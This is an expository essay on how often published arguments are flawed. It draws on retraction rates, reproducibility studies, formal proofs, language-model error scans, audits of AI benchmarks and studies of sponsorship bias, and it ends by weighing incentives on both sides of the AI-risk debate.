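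Suppose a reader thinks an argument has a 30% chance of being flawed, with 10% each for a flaw in the theory, the model and the calculation. A reviewer catches 5% of theory flaws, 20% of model flaws and 50% of calculation flaws. If the reviewer finds none, the chance that the argument is flawed falls to about 24%. The chance of a calculation flaw falls from 10% to about 5%, while the chance of a theory flaw stays at about 10%.

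## How often published arguments turn out to be flawed

The starting points of 10%, 30% and 60% in these calculations were assumptions. A reader can choose a better starting point if someone has counted the flaws in a large group of similar arguments. Researchers have done this for many kinds of published work, with results ranging from fewer than one in a thousand to nearly one in two. Much of the difference comes from how they defined an error and how hard they looked for errors.

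### The figures from 2008

Ord and colleagues began with retractions, in which a journal formally withdraws a paper. They cited Cokol and colleagues (2007), who found that journals in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research, had retracted 6.3 of every 100,000 papers. Cokol and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as top-tier journals. Ord and colleagues treated the retraction rate as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since a journal retracts a paper only when the flaw matters and other researchers notice it.

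García-Berthou and Alcaraz (2004) sampled papers from *Nature* and the *BMJ* and found that about 11% of the statistical results were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying errors. Panko (1998) reported that audits of spreadsheets in everyday use found errors in about 88% of them.

The 11% is a share of individual results and the 88% is a share of whole spreadsheets, so the difference in error rates is smaller than it looks. If errors are independent, a spreadsheet with 210 formulas, each with a 1% chance of an error, has an 88% chance of containing at least one. On the same assumption, a paper with ten statistical results, each with an 11% chance of being wrong, has a 69% chance of containing at least one wrong result. Neither the 11% nor the 88% measures how many errors changed a conclusion, and rounding errors usually do not.

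### Retractions and scrutiny

*The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) counted retractions among 107 million works published between 1992 and 2021. Journals had retracted about 31,000 of them, or 0.03%. The rate for works published in 2021 was 0.12%, about twenty times the raw figure from 2007, and the rate had doubled every 5.6 years on average. Other counts vary with the sample and period. *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens* (2025) reports rates of 2 to 8 per 10,000 from earlier studies.

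The increase does not show that papers have become worse. Leaving fraud aside, a retraction requires a flaw, someone who finds it and a journal that acts, so

retraction rate = flaw rate × share of flaws found × share of those that lead to retraction

If 12% of papers were flawed, a retraction rate of 0.12% would mean that one flawed paper in a hundred was retracted. The retraction rate could double because authors made twice as many errors or because readers found twice as many.

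Venturini and colleagues say they cannot separate these explanations. They cite, as a sign of better detection, a fall in the median delay between publication and retraction from about 21 years for papers from 1992 to about two years for recent ones. Part of that fall occurs because long delays cannot yet appear among recent papers. Journals have had more than thirty years to retract a paper from 1992 but only about six to retract one from 2019.

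Papers are also retracted for both honest errors and fraud. Ord and colleagues cite a count in which unintentional errors caused 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002, but Venturini and colleagues cite studies of biomedical research that attribute most retractions to misconduct. The 0.12% figure is therefore a poor measure of how often competent, honest authors make serious mistakes.

Direct checks suggest that the retraction rate also far understates how often papers are flawed. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values*, a paper about trials in spine research, cites a close examination of 100 clinical trials, which found mathematical or factual discrepancies in 42 of the 50 retracted trials and 24 of the 50 unretracted ones. Many of these may be trivial. But even if only one in ten of those 24 unretracted trials had a serious discrepancy, the flaw rate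 among unretracted trials would be nearly 5%, or forty times the retraction rate for 2021.

### Checking the statistics and rerunning the code

A program called statcheck can detect some errors automatically by recalculating the p-values of an article's statistical tests. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Etemady and Roettger ran the program on 13,065 linguistics articles published between 2000 and 2023. Of the articles that used significance tests, 49% had at least one p-value that did not match the other reported numbers, and 12% had a mismatch that may have affected the statistical conclusion.

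The 12% is closer to a rate of flaws than the 49% is, though an article's argument can still hold without one of its tests. Statcheck also makes mistakes. *How Transparent and Reproducible Are Studies That Use Animal Models* notes that it misses statistics in an unusual format and can misread the symbol for a chi-square test.

*Statistical Reporting Quality in Physical Medicine and Rehabilitation Journals* reports a much lower rate. Of the 433 articles checked, only nine (2.1%) had inconsistent p-values, though 49 (11.3%) had contradictions between the text, tables and figures. The rehabilitation researchers may not have been more careful than the linguists, because about half of their articles gave p-values only as a range, such as "below .05", which is harder to contradict than an exact number.

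A more demanding test is to repeat a paper's whole analysis on its original data. In a large project on the social and behavioural sciences, Miske and 127 co-authors tried to do this for papers published between 2009 and 2018. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, they could get data for only 24% of 600 papers. Of the 143 papers they tested, they reproduced 54% precisely and 74% at least approximately. Where the original data and code were both available, the figures were 77% and 91%.

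The 26% that failed even the looser test is a rough estimate of the rate of calculation flaws. It may be too high, because missing instructions can prevent a reanalysis from reproducing a correct result, or too low, because authors who could not supply their data may have made more mistakes than those who did.

Journals that require authors to share data and code do better. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* (2026) reports on 110 articles from such journals. Other researchers reproduced the results of about 85% by running the same code on the same data, according to the political scientist Kyle Saunders's newsletter, *Half the Building Is Still Standing (Or, On Nature's SocSci Replication Piece)*. When the researchers varied the analysis to check robustness, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant and kept the same direction, and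 the median effect was 99% of its original size.

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covers 274 claims from 164 papers that other researchers tested with new data. Of these claims, 151 (55%) held up. Karolinska Institutet (2026), a Swedish medical university, gives a figure of 49% for the 164 papers. A sound study can fail to replicate because it drew an unlucky sample or because new circumstances changed the answer, so a failed replication does not prove a flaw. But the replication rate is a better guide than the retraction rate to how often published claims are true.

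### What formal proofs expose

Mathematics should be easier to check, since a proof does not depend on a sample. In the programming language Lean, a computer accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. Formalising a paper means rewriting it in Lean, including all the steps that the authors left to the reader.

Tan (2026), in *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, formalised the major results of a number theory paper by Hölzl, Kleine and Stephan. Tan found many errors and omissions in the process and dealt with all of them in the final version. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that formalises papers with their authors' help, and reports results for its developers' own work. In a paper on optimal transport, the system proved all twelve results as printed. In one on neural causal models, it proved 20 of 29 and refuted two that could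 not be repaired, though neither was a main result.

The proofs in the algebra paper *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) had passed several independent reviews by AI systems. When the author asked the language model GPT-5.6-Sol to formalise the paper, gaps appeared in two of the arguments within a day or so, and the model repaired them. A week later, a comparison with the manuscript showed that the formal version still relied on assumptions that the paper did not make, and removing them took further work.

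These cases suggest that small errors are common in mathematics and that main results usually survive them. They can't give us a base rate, because people choose which papers to formalise and sometimes choose ones they know to be wrong. *KAPPA* (2026), for example, describes testing a tool on three statistics papers with published corrections. The tool found every published error and raised no false alarms. One error was a false statement, and the other two were gaps in the proofs of true theorems. The detection rate is encouraging, but it comes from only three papers.

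Formalising can also introduce errors. *Maestro* (2026) lists 22 statements in mathematical benchmarks that an AI system proved false, and most were mistranslations of correct mathematics. In one, the translator meant the value of a function at one half, but Lean parsed the expression as half the value of the function at one. *Maestro* describes only one of the 22 as already wrong in the source paper. Lean also cannot check whether a proof's assumptions are true of the world, so it could have accepted Lord Kelvin's calculation of the Earth's age, which left out radioactive heat.

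### Scans by language models

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for mistakes in 2,500 randomly chosen papers from the leading AI conferences ICLR and NeurIPS and the journal TMLR. One copy of the model looked for errors with a clear right answer, such as wrong formulas or miscalculated averages, and a second copy tried to remove false alarms. Together they flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, and 4.7 per paper on average.

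Most of these were minor. The share of papers with a "potentially substantive" mistake is more relevant, and it was 24% for ICLR, 31% for NeurIPS and 36% for TMLR, or about 27% overall. That category still covers more than flaws, since it includes mistakes that could merely confuse a typical reader. For instance, one paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million. Another had a faulty step in the proof of its first theorem, which is closer to a flaw.

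The researchers checked 316 flagged mistakes themselves and confirmed 263, or 83%. The model had called 76 of the confirmed mistakes substantive, and the researchers agreed on 62 of those. If both rates apply generally, and each affected paper had only one such flag, the share of papers with a real substantive mistake would fall from 27% to about 18%. Mistakes the model missed would raise that share. When the researchers planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, the model found 60% of them, about twice the share that the *BMJ*'s reviewers had found in medical papers.

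The average number of mistakes flagged in a NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The same model checked every paper, so greater scrutiny cannot explain this rise, though it might explain the rise in retractions. The number also rose when the model checked only the first ten pages, so longer appendices cannot fully explain it either. AI papers therefore probably contain more errors than they used to.

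A scan for errors would be nearly worthless if nobody confirmed its findings. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) describes an experiment in which three other models labelled articles from eight journals as having "clear errors" or not. They flagged most articles, and one model flagged almost all of them. The choice of model affected the result much more than the choice of journal.

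### Errors in the tests of AI systems

Many arguments about AI catastrophe depend on how capable AI systems are and how fast they are improving. The evidence often comes from benchmarks, sets of problems with a fixed scoring method. In 2026, audits found many errors in several of the best-known benchmarks.

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems, written and vetted by experts and maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review of the whole set, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 147 of the original 350, or 42% (changelog of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). The share was 38% among the research-level problems in Tier 4 and 43% among the rest.

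According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch AI's posts, correcting the errors raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar. An argument that one model was better at mathematics than another would therefore probably still hold after the correction. But if someone had argued from the low scores that AI systems were still far from solving such problems, their argument would have been weaker than it looked.

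OpenAI audited two programming benchmarks in which a model has to change real software so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI had built the first, SWE-bench Verified, by having three experts review each candidate problem and keeping 500. Its later audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), covered 138 of these and found serious faults in at least 59.4%, or about 82 problems. The most common fault was a test that required a detail the problem didn't mention, such as a function's name, and so rejected correct solutions.

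The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems, which OpenAI chose because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. That selection favors faulty problems, because a test that rejects correct solutions makes a model fail. If the other 362 had no faults, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 16%. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because tests that are too lenient let wrong solutions pass, and problems with such tests would mostly be among those that o3 appeared to solve. Even 16% is high for problems that three experts had each approved.

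OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the flagged tasks to be broken, and a separate team of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. These are 27% and 34% of all 731 tasks, and OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. Unlike the 59.4%, this estimate is a share of all the tasks, but nobody looked closely at the 445 that the filter passed.

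Faulty benchmarks can make AI look better as well as worse. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 34% of the tasks were broken, the top model must have passed broken tasks that made up at least 14% of the benchmark. Lenient tests may explain some of these passes, and models may also have seen the solutions in training. On the older benchmark, GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and the models OpenAI tested could recite parts of some problems or their solutions.

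*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports the most lopsided result. Auditors examined 152 cases from three benchmarks drawn from public sources and found the benchmark or its grader at fault in 148 (97%) and the model at fault in four. Corrected scores were 46 percentage points higher on average. Like OpenAI's 59.4%, the 97% is a share of the audited cases, not the error rate of a whole benchmark.

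These are rates of faulty problems, so none of them can be used directly as the probability that an argument is flawed. They matter because faulty data can make an argument flawed even if its author reasoned perfectly. A forecaster who relied on FrontierMath scores in 2025 could not have found these errors by checking their own work.

### Does the rate depend on the source?

Some groups of authors have far more retractions than others. According to Venturini and colleagues, papers from China and India were retracted at about 4.5 times the global rate in 2021, and papers from the United States at about a fifth of it. Two or three publishers accounted for half of all retractions that year. The rate in computer science was also about 4.5 times the global rate, or roughly 0.5%, but this figure may be inflated because databases cover the field's conference papers unevenly.

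Raw counts exaggerate some of these differences. Chemistry World's *More than half of all retracted papers are from China, analysis finds* describes a study of 46,000 retractions, and RetractBASE's *2025 Annual report* ranks Jilin University first among institutions, with 789, but neither count adjusts for how much each country or university publishes. Scrutiny affects even the adjusted rates. Venturini and colleagues suggest that English-language journals may look harder at papers by non-native speakers, and that businesses that sell fake papers may account for part of the pattern. Neither factor helps much in judging an argument by a known researcher in any country.

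The weight an author's track record deserves depends on whether a few authors produce most of the errors. Venturini and colleagues offer only indirect evidence on this. They found that the share of active authors with a retracted paper doubled every 5.7 years, almost exactly as fast as the share of retracted papers. If a few authors with many retractions had caused the growth, the share of authors affected should have risen more slowly. This is evidence against that explanation of the growth, but it doesn't show how unevenly errors are spread among authors at any one time.

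It is also hard to establish whether one error predicts another. The close examination of 100 clinical trials found discrepancies in 84% of retracted trials and 48% of the others. Finding a discrepancy therefore multiplies by 1.75 the odds that a trial was retracted, and finding none multiplies them by 0.31, so finding none is more informative. But this reasoning may be circular, because some trials may have been retracted for discrepancies that someone had already noticed.

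Bianchi and colleagues' scan offers another way to test whether careless authors make most of the mistakes. If they do, the number per paper should vary more than it would by chance. The reported average of 4.66 has a standard error of 0.04, which implies a standard deviation of about 2. Mistakes scattered at random, at the same rate in every paper, would give about 2.2. The counts show no sign of clustering, but this probably reflects the checker more than the authors. AI papers differ in length and difficulty, so their true error counts should vary more than this. The model may tend to list four or five problems for any paper, much as human reviewers seem to list two or three.

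An author's good reputation may predict little once a paper has appeared in a good journal. In the 110 economics and political science articles, robustness did not correlate with the authors' characteristics. The sample is small enough to hide a modest effect, and leading journals had already filtered out weaker work. Still, the result gives a reader little reason to prefer one article in such a journal to another because of who wrote it. Etemady and Roettger also found similar rates of inconsistency across the 13 linguistics journals they studied.

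The evidence on open data is mixed. Miske and co-authors had more success reproducing papers that came with data and code, and *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports higher reproducibility for journals that require data sharing, for newer papers, and for economics and political science. In the 110 articles, robustness did not correlate with data availability, but all of them came from journals that require sharing, so there may have been too little variation to detect an effect. Sharing data also makes an analysis easier to repeat but does not improve its assumptions.

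The result of a check can depend on who does the checking as well as on who wrote the paper. In the same 110 articles, more experienced checking teams found lower levels of robustness. A source checked only by inexperienced teams may therefore have a better record than it deserves.

### Choosing a comparison group

AI catastrophe has never happened, so an argument about it belongs to no obvious group of past arguments. The table shows how the choice of group affects a reader of two of the earlier reports. One report puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000, and she would estimate 2% instead if she knew its argument was flawed. The other puts the chance at 99%, and she would estimate 10% instead.

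| Comparison group | Starting flaw probability | Estimate after the 1-in-100,000 report | Estimate after the 99% report |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers published in 2021, by retraction | 0.12% | 1 in 29,000 | 99% |
| Physics calculations with 30 simple steps | 3% | 1 in 1,600 | 96% |
| AI research papers, adjusted for false alarms | 18% | 1 in 280 | 83% |
| Economic and political estimates, by robustness | 28% | 1 in 180 | 74% |
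| Famous failures (assumed figure) | 95% | 1 in 53 | 14% |

The 3% for physics comes from a guess by Ord and colleagues that people who assess risks make one mistake per thousand simple calculations. They reasoned that hospital staff make dosing errors about 1% to 2% of the time and that risk assessors are probably more careful. Over 30 independent calculations, the guessed rate gives a 3% chance of at least one mistake. This estimate suits an argument like the strangelet one, in which most steps apply well-tested physics. It suits arguments about AI less well, because it allows only for mistakes in calculation and there is no tested theory of how advanced AI systems will behave.

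Economic forecasts are more similar in this respect, since they also depend on how companies and governments will act. But counting the forecasts that came out wrong would not measure flaws, because a forecast that gives a recession a 10% chance can be sound even if the recession happens. The table instead uses a stand-in of 28%, the share of estimates that failed a robustness check. The estimates checked describe existing data, while a forecast has to extend the same kind of model to conditions nobody has observed, so a forecast should usually have a higher chance of being flawed.

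Sceptics sometimes compare warnings about AI with past predictions that the world was about to end. The comparison has some merit, because those predictions show that intelligent people can build elaborate and sincere arguments for a catastrophe that never comes. But as a base rate, the record of failed predictions has the same bias as the Earth's long survival in the collider debate, since nobody would be left to count a prediction of human extinction that came true.

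The group is also defined by its conclusion, so a careful argument for catastrophe gets the same flaw probability as a foolish one. Someone on the other side could also collect failed assurances of safety, such as the predicted yield of the Castle Bravo bomb or the 1999 claim that no foreseeable collider could make a black hole. Every argument in that group would be wrong too, because only failed assurances were selected. A fair group would include all arguments of a certain kind, whether they predicted disaster or safety, and whether or not they failed.

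A reader who cannot decide between two groups can average their rates, since her final estimate changes in proportion to the flaw probability. Equal weight on physics and economics gives about 15%. She can also use a different group's rate for each part of the argument, such as the 3% for the calculations and the 28% for the model. Even with a perfect theory, the flaw probability is then 1 − (0.97 × 0.72), or about 30%. It rises to 37% if she is 90% sure that the theory is adequate, and to 65% if she is only 50% sure. She has to judge the theory's adequacy herself, because none of the counts above measures how often a theory of something unprecedented turns out to be adequate.

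## Studies of how an author's incentives affect conclusions

The comparison groups in that table mix authors who had a stake in their results with authors who had none. Researchers can separate the two in medicine and compare their results, because companies pay for many trials of their own drugs and devices, while governments, universities and charities pay for others.

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the company's product worked (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The evidence on harms came from only four papers and was too limited to show whether the two groups differed.

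The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their own results less often, with a ratio of 0.83. A careful reader can catch that problem by comparing the two. The other problems are harder to catch, because sponsored studies did no worse than others on the standard checks of quality, such as whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments fairly and kept track of them afterwards. They did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment. Someone who graded the papers with the usual checklist would therefore have rated the sponsored ones at least as highly as the others.

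Two later studies found effects of similar relative size. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies*, which covers 157 trials, reports positive main results in 85% of industry-funded trials and 67% of others, a significant difference. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a 2026 review of hand surgery, reports corresponding rates of 46.9% and 37.3%, a difference that was not significant. Industry-funded trials were 1.27 times as likely as others to have positive results in the first study and 1.26 times as likely in the second. The hand surgery trials thus show about the same gap as the Cochrane review, but with too little data to rule out chance.

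Some estimates of the influence of funding are smaller. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, cites a review of eight studies that compared similar trials with more and less influence from industry funders. Effects were 12% more favourable on average where the funder had a strong influence, with an interval of 3% to 19%. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found no link between funding and the size of effects in cardiovascular trials, but only 12% of its trials lacked industry money, so the comparison group was small.

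A ratio of 1.27 compares how often sponsored and independent studies favour a drug, not how often they are flawed. If 60 of every 100 independent studies favour a drug, about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The extra 16 make up 21% of the favourable sponsored results, and they would be favourable because of the sponsor if sponsored and independent studies test equally good drugs. But companies may spend their money on their most promising products, which would produce more favourable results without any bias.

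### The same two drugs under different sponsors

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided this problem by comparing trials of the same drugs. For example, Wyeth paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding. With so few trials, a gap at least that wide in Wyeth's favour would arise by chance about 12% of the time, so the example is weak evidence by itself.

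Oostrom collected trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics in which the same pair of drugs had been tested under different sponsors. A drug looked 49% more effective when its own manufacturer was involved. It was also 10 percentage points more likely to beat the alternatives by a statistically significant margin, compared with an average of 24%. The gap was larger between trials with different industry sponsors than between industry and independent trials. This fits an explanation by incentives, because a rival company wants the opposite result, while an independent team has no favourite.

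Companies do test better drugs and choose weaker competitors to test them against, but neither habit can explain Oostrom's result, because Oostrom compared trials that tested the same drugs against each other. Timing could matter, because a drug needs good early results to win approval and its later results may be more ordinary. When Oostrom used only trials from after approval, the effect shrank by 15% but remained significant.

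The sponsored trials also had similar doses, lengths and patients. Adjusting for these features barely changed the estimate, though a sponsor might still have influenced something the data did not record, such as how closely doctors monitored the patients.

Most of the sponsorship effect arose after the trials ended, because sponsored trials were more likely to be published when the sponsor's drug had done well. This pattern was much weaker for unsponsored drugs. Of 163 suitable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, Oostrom could find results for only 23%. The sponsorship effect was smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register a trial before it started. Attitudes to openness also changed in those years, so registration may not explain all of the decrease.

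### Why the finished paper looks sound

Suppose a company runs 20 trials of a drug that does nothing. Each trial has a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the drug's favour, so the chance of at least one such result is about 40%. If the company publishes only one such trial, a reviewer can check every line of the paper and find no mistake. The conclusion is still wrong, because it ignores the other 19 trials.

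According to the James Lind Library, which documents the history of treatment testing, an important step in finding results missing from journals came in 2008, when Turner and colleagues compared published papers on 74 antidepressant trials with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have seen 48 apparently positive trials out of 51, with no way to tell which 11 the regulator had not considered positive.

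Sponsors can also influence a result long before there is anything to publish. The Cochrane reviewers' list, as Medical Xpress (2017) reported it, begins with how a study frames its question. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a survey of research sponsored by the food industry, in which 40% of the projects were about lack of exercise and 10% were about highly processed food. Even if every project were excellent, someone who summarised them all would get the impression that obesity is mostly about exercise.

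The choice of comparison can also lead to a flawed argument even when the trial is sound. For example, a trial may correctly show that a drug is better than a placebo, but someone may then cite it to argue that the drug is the best available. *The intersections of industry* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another product of the same company or a different dose of itself. *Efficacy of Levetiracetam in Patients With Pediatric Epilepsy*, a review of 25 trials of an epilepsy drug, also found a strong association between who paid for a trial and what the drug was compared with.

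Authors also choose which outcomes to report. Chan and colleagues compared 274 trial protocols from a Danish ethics committee with the papers that followed, and found that whether an outcome was reported depended partly on its statistical significance. The investigators denied holding anything back, despite clear evidence that they had. Some may have lied, but others may have thought the results they left out were unimportant.

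Control over data seems to matter as well as money. *Conclusions of clinical trials assessing monoclonal antibodies and sponsored by pharmaceutical industry* examined 82 industry-sponsored trials of antibody drugs. It found a positive direction of effect in 81% of trials where the funder owned the data and the right to publish, and in 63% of the rest, though the sample is small enough for chance to explain the difference. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 industry-sponsored trials and found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded by industry alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Publishing the full protocol made no clear difference.

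A reviewer who sees only the manuscript has almost no chance of detecting a flaw produced by these mechanisms, so a clean review barely lowers the chance that such a flaw exists. A public register makes detection more likely because it shows what is missing. Combining many studies does not solve the problem, because a summary inherits the gaps in the studies it covers and its authors may have interests of their own. *Scoping Review of Published Oncology Meta-analyses in High-Impact Oncology Journals* found that meta-analyses were more often favourable when industry had sponsored them or paid their authors.

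An author's incentives do not always favour positive results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that, in animal studies of these cholesterol-lowering drugs, independent experiments gave larger estimates of benefit. One possible reason is that a company deciding whether to pay for human trials loses money if it overestimates a drug's benefit, while an academic gains from a striking result. Even so, 95% of the industry-sponsored papers had conclusions that favoured the statin, compared with 75% of the others. A reader has to consider what the author stood to gain at the time, which may differ from what the industry wants in general.

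### Motives other than money

Attachment to a theory can have similar effects, even when the work is arithmetic and nobody is paid to reach a particular result. Johnson describes an example from a history of such cases by the physicist Monwhea Jeng. Researchers looking for free quarks, which should carry a fraction of the usual electric charge, did long calculations and got values that matched the theory very well. They then repeated the work blind, with a random number added to the data and removed only at the end, and the match disappeared.

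Psychotherapy researchers call a preference for one treatment "allegiance" and have studied how it relates to results. Luborsky and colleagues reported in 1999 that, across 29 comparisons of treatments, the researchers' preferences correlated at 0.85 with which treatment did better. A later overview of 30 meta-analyses by Munder and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.26, much weaker but not trivial. Part of the correlation may not come from bias. Therapists may prefer a treatment because they have seen it work, or deliver it better because they believe in it.

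Colleagues can punish a disloyal opinion too. Johnson cites a medical researcher who doubted many Lyme disease diagnoses and told a reporter he would be "as good as dead" if the newspaper quoted him. When Francesco Calogero criticised the collider safety reports, he thanked several colleagues without naming them, so nobody would associate them with his view.

Declarations of financial interest don't show whether an author's reputation depends on a conclusion. Someone who has spent twenty years arguing that advanced AI will escape human control, or calling the idea science fiction, has a reputation at stake.

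### What a judge could ask about the physicists

Courts must regularly weigh testimony they cannot check. Johnson asked how a judge should handle a request to stop the Large Hadron Collider, and proposed that the judge examine the people making the argument and the form it takes instead of trying to settle the physics.

Johnson raises concerns about who wrote the safety assessments. He thinks there would be a scandal if a drug company tried to sell a product on the word of five employees, who relied in turn on another employee and a scientist about to visit the company. He also says that three of the Brookhaven report's four authors were experimental physicists who planned to use the new machine. This cannot be quite right, because two of the four, Robert Jaffe and Frank Wilczek, are theorists. A judge would still want to know which authors expected to work at Brookhaven.

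Defenders of the collider replied that physicists love their children and would not risk destroying the Earth. Johnson answers that nobody accuses them of wanting a disaster. The question is whether they would accept a larger risk than other people would to run an experiment they had waited decades for. The Brookhaven committee was comfortable with a one in several thousand chance of disaster, which suggests that some physicists would.

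A judge could also ask what a physicist would gain or lose by dissenting. If she speaks out and the machine proves harmless, her colleagues will laugh at her. If her warning stops the machine, nobody will ever know whether she was right, and the whole field will blame her. If the disaster happens, she will not live to benefit from being right. The silence of insiders is therefore weak evidence of safety. If five people in a laboratory have serious doubts and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of voicing them, all five will stay silent 59% of the time.

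An author's stake in the conclusion should worry a reader more when the argument depends on judgement at many points. Johnson points out that no amount of self-interest could convince someone that 2 + 2 = 5, but that someone making a long argument with many assumptions has repeated chances to choose convenient ones.

His last test compares what experts say about their own project with what they say elsewhere. The physicist Lisa Randall thought the danger from the collider was negligible and that it was reasonable to trust the experts. In the same book, she argued that financial experts had ignored unlikely disasters and had conflicts of interest, and that any risk assessment may rest on wrong assumptions. She noticed the tension and admitted she didn't quite know how to resolve it. There may be a good reason to trust physicists more than bankers, such as the evidence from cosmic rays, but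 an expert faced with this comparison has to state that reason.

Johnson called himself agnostic about whether the collider was dangerous. He wanted a court to hear both sides, partly because a judge can order people to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. An ordinary reader has no such power and will learn less from the same questions. Johnson also spends far more time on the physicists' motives than on those of their critics, but a fair court would question both groups, since the critics could gain attention from an alarming claim.

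### Who gains from which conclusion about AI

The table sets out what the main parties to the AI debate could gain. These are plausible incentives, not measured effects.

| Party | Possible gain if people think a catastrophe is likely | Possible gain if people think it is unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Products seem powerful, and costly rules may burden smaller rivals | Fewer rules and calmer customers |
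| Safety organisations and their funders | Donations, recruits, influence and a justification for past grants | Easier relations with companies and sceptical officials |
| Academic critics | Grants for those who turn to safety research | Vindication, and more attention to the present harms that many of them study |
| Investors | Protection for companies that are already ahead | Higher valuations and faster growth |
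| Officials | New powers and budgets | Economic growth without a fight with industry |

Safety organisations have a fairly clear stake in one direction, whereas a developer could gain or lose from the same warning.

Research on industry money in AI has mostly counted its recipients. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. At four leading universities, more than half of the AI faculty whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. This shows that many academics have an incentive, but not that it has changed their conclusions. A test like Oostrom's would need several teams with different funders to assess the same AI system in the same way, and it would have to include unpublished assessments.

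People on both sides accuse each other of arguing for financial gain. In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused the developer Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that would suit it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had supported a California law whose main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares start-ups. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wanted to burden small competitors, but it doesn't address the charge that frightening claims are good advertising. Sacks was a technology investor, so readers should allow for his interests too.

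In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made the opposite charge in an open letter, arguing that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was important. A company can also argue that an unsafe product would ruin it. That argument holds for ordinary accidents but is weaker for a catastrophe, because a company cannot lose more than it has, however many people are harmed.

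### Words that cost something

If either charge is true, companies will say what serves them, so statements and actions against the speaker's own interests, including some resignations, are the most informative. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it and expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth, although OpenAI later let former staff keep their shares. NDTV reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, before his equity vested, and warned that AI could kill everyone.

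Such a sacrifice is hard to explain as marketing. It is good evidence that the person is sincere, though not that they are right. Resignations also pose a selection problem much like the one with unpublished trials. If one employee in a hundred at a company of 3,000 comes to expect catastrophe for bad reasons, 30 people might resign in alarm, and newspapers do not report on the 2,970 who carry on working. One resignation is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Resignations by a large share of the people who know a system best would be much stronger evidence.

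The July 2026 staff letter *Pacing the Frontier* is more ambiguous. Slower development could reduce the value of a signer's shares, but signers keep those shares and usually their jobs. Signers who work together and read the same arguments are also not independent witnesses.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, proposed outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others. That commitment goes against its interest to the extent that evaluators can find and publish things the company would rather hide. The call for coordination goes against its interest much less, because it binds nobody until competitors agree, and a company near the front might welcome an agreement that preserved the companies' relative positions.

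Bovens and Hartmann's model gives a simple way to treat statements like this. If a reader thinks a warning is equally likely to serve or hurt the company, she gives assertion rates of 0.9 and 0.1 equal weight, for an average of 0.5. She should then update exactly as if the company had no stake. In the earlier example, that update raised her probability from 5% to 23%.

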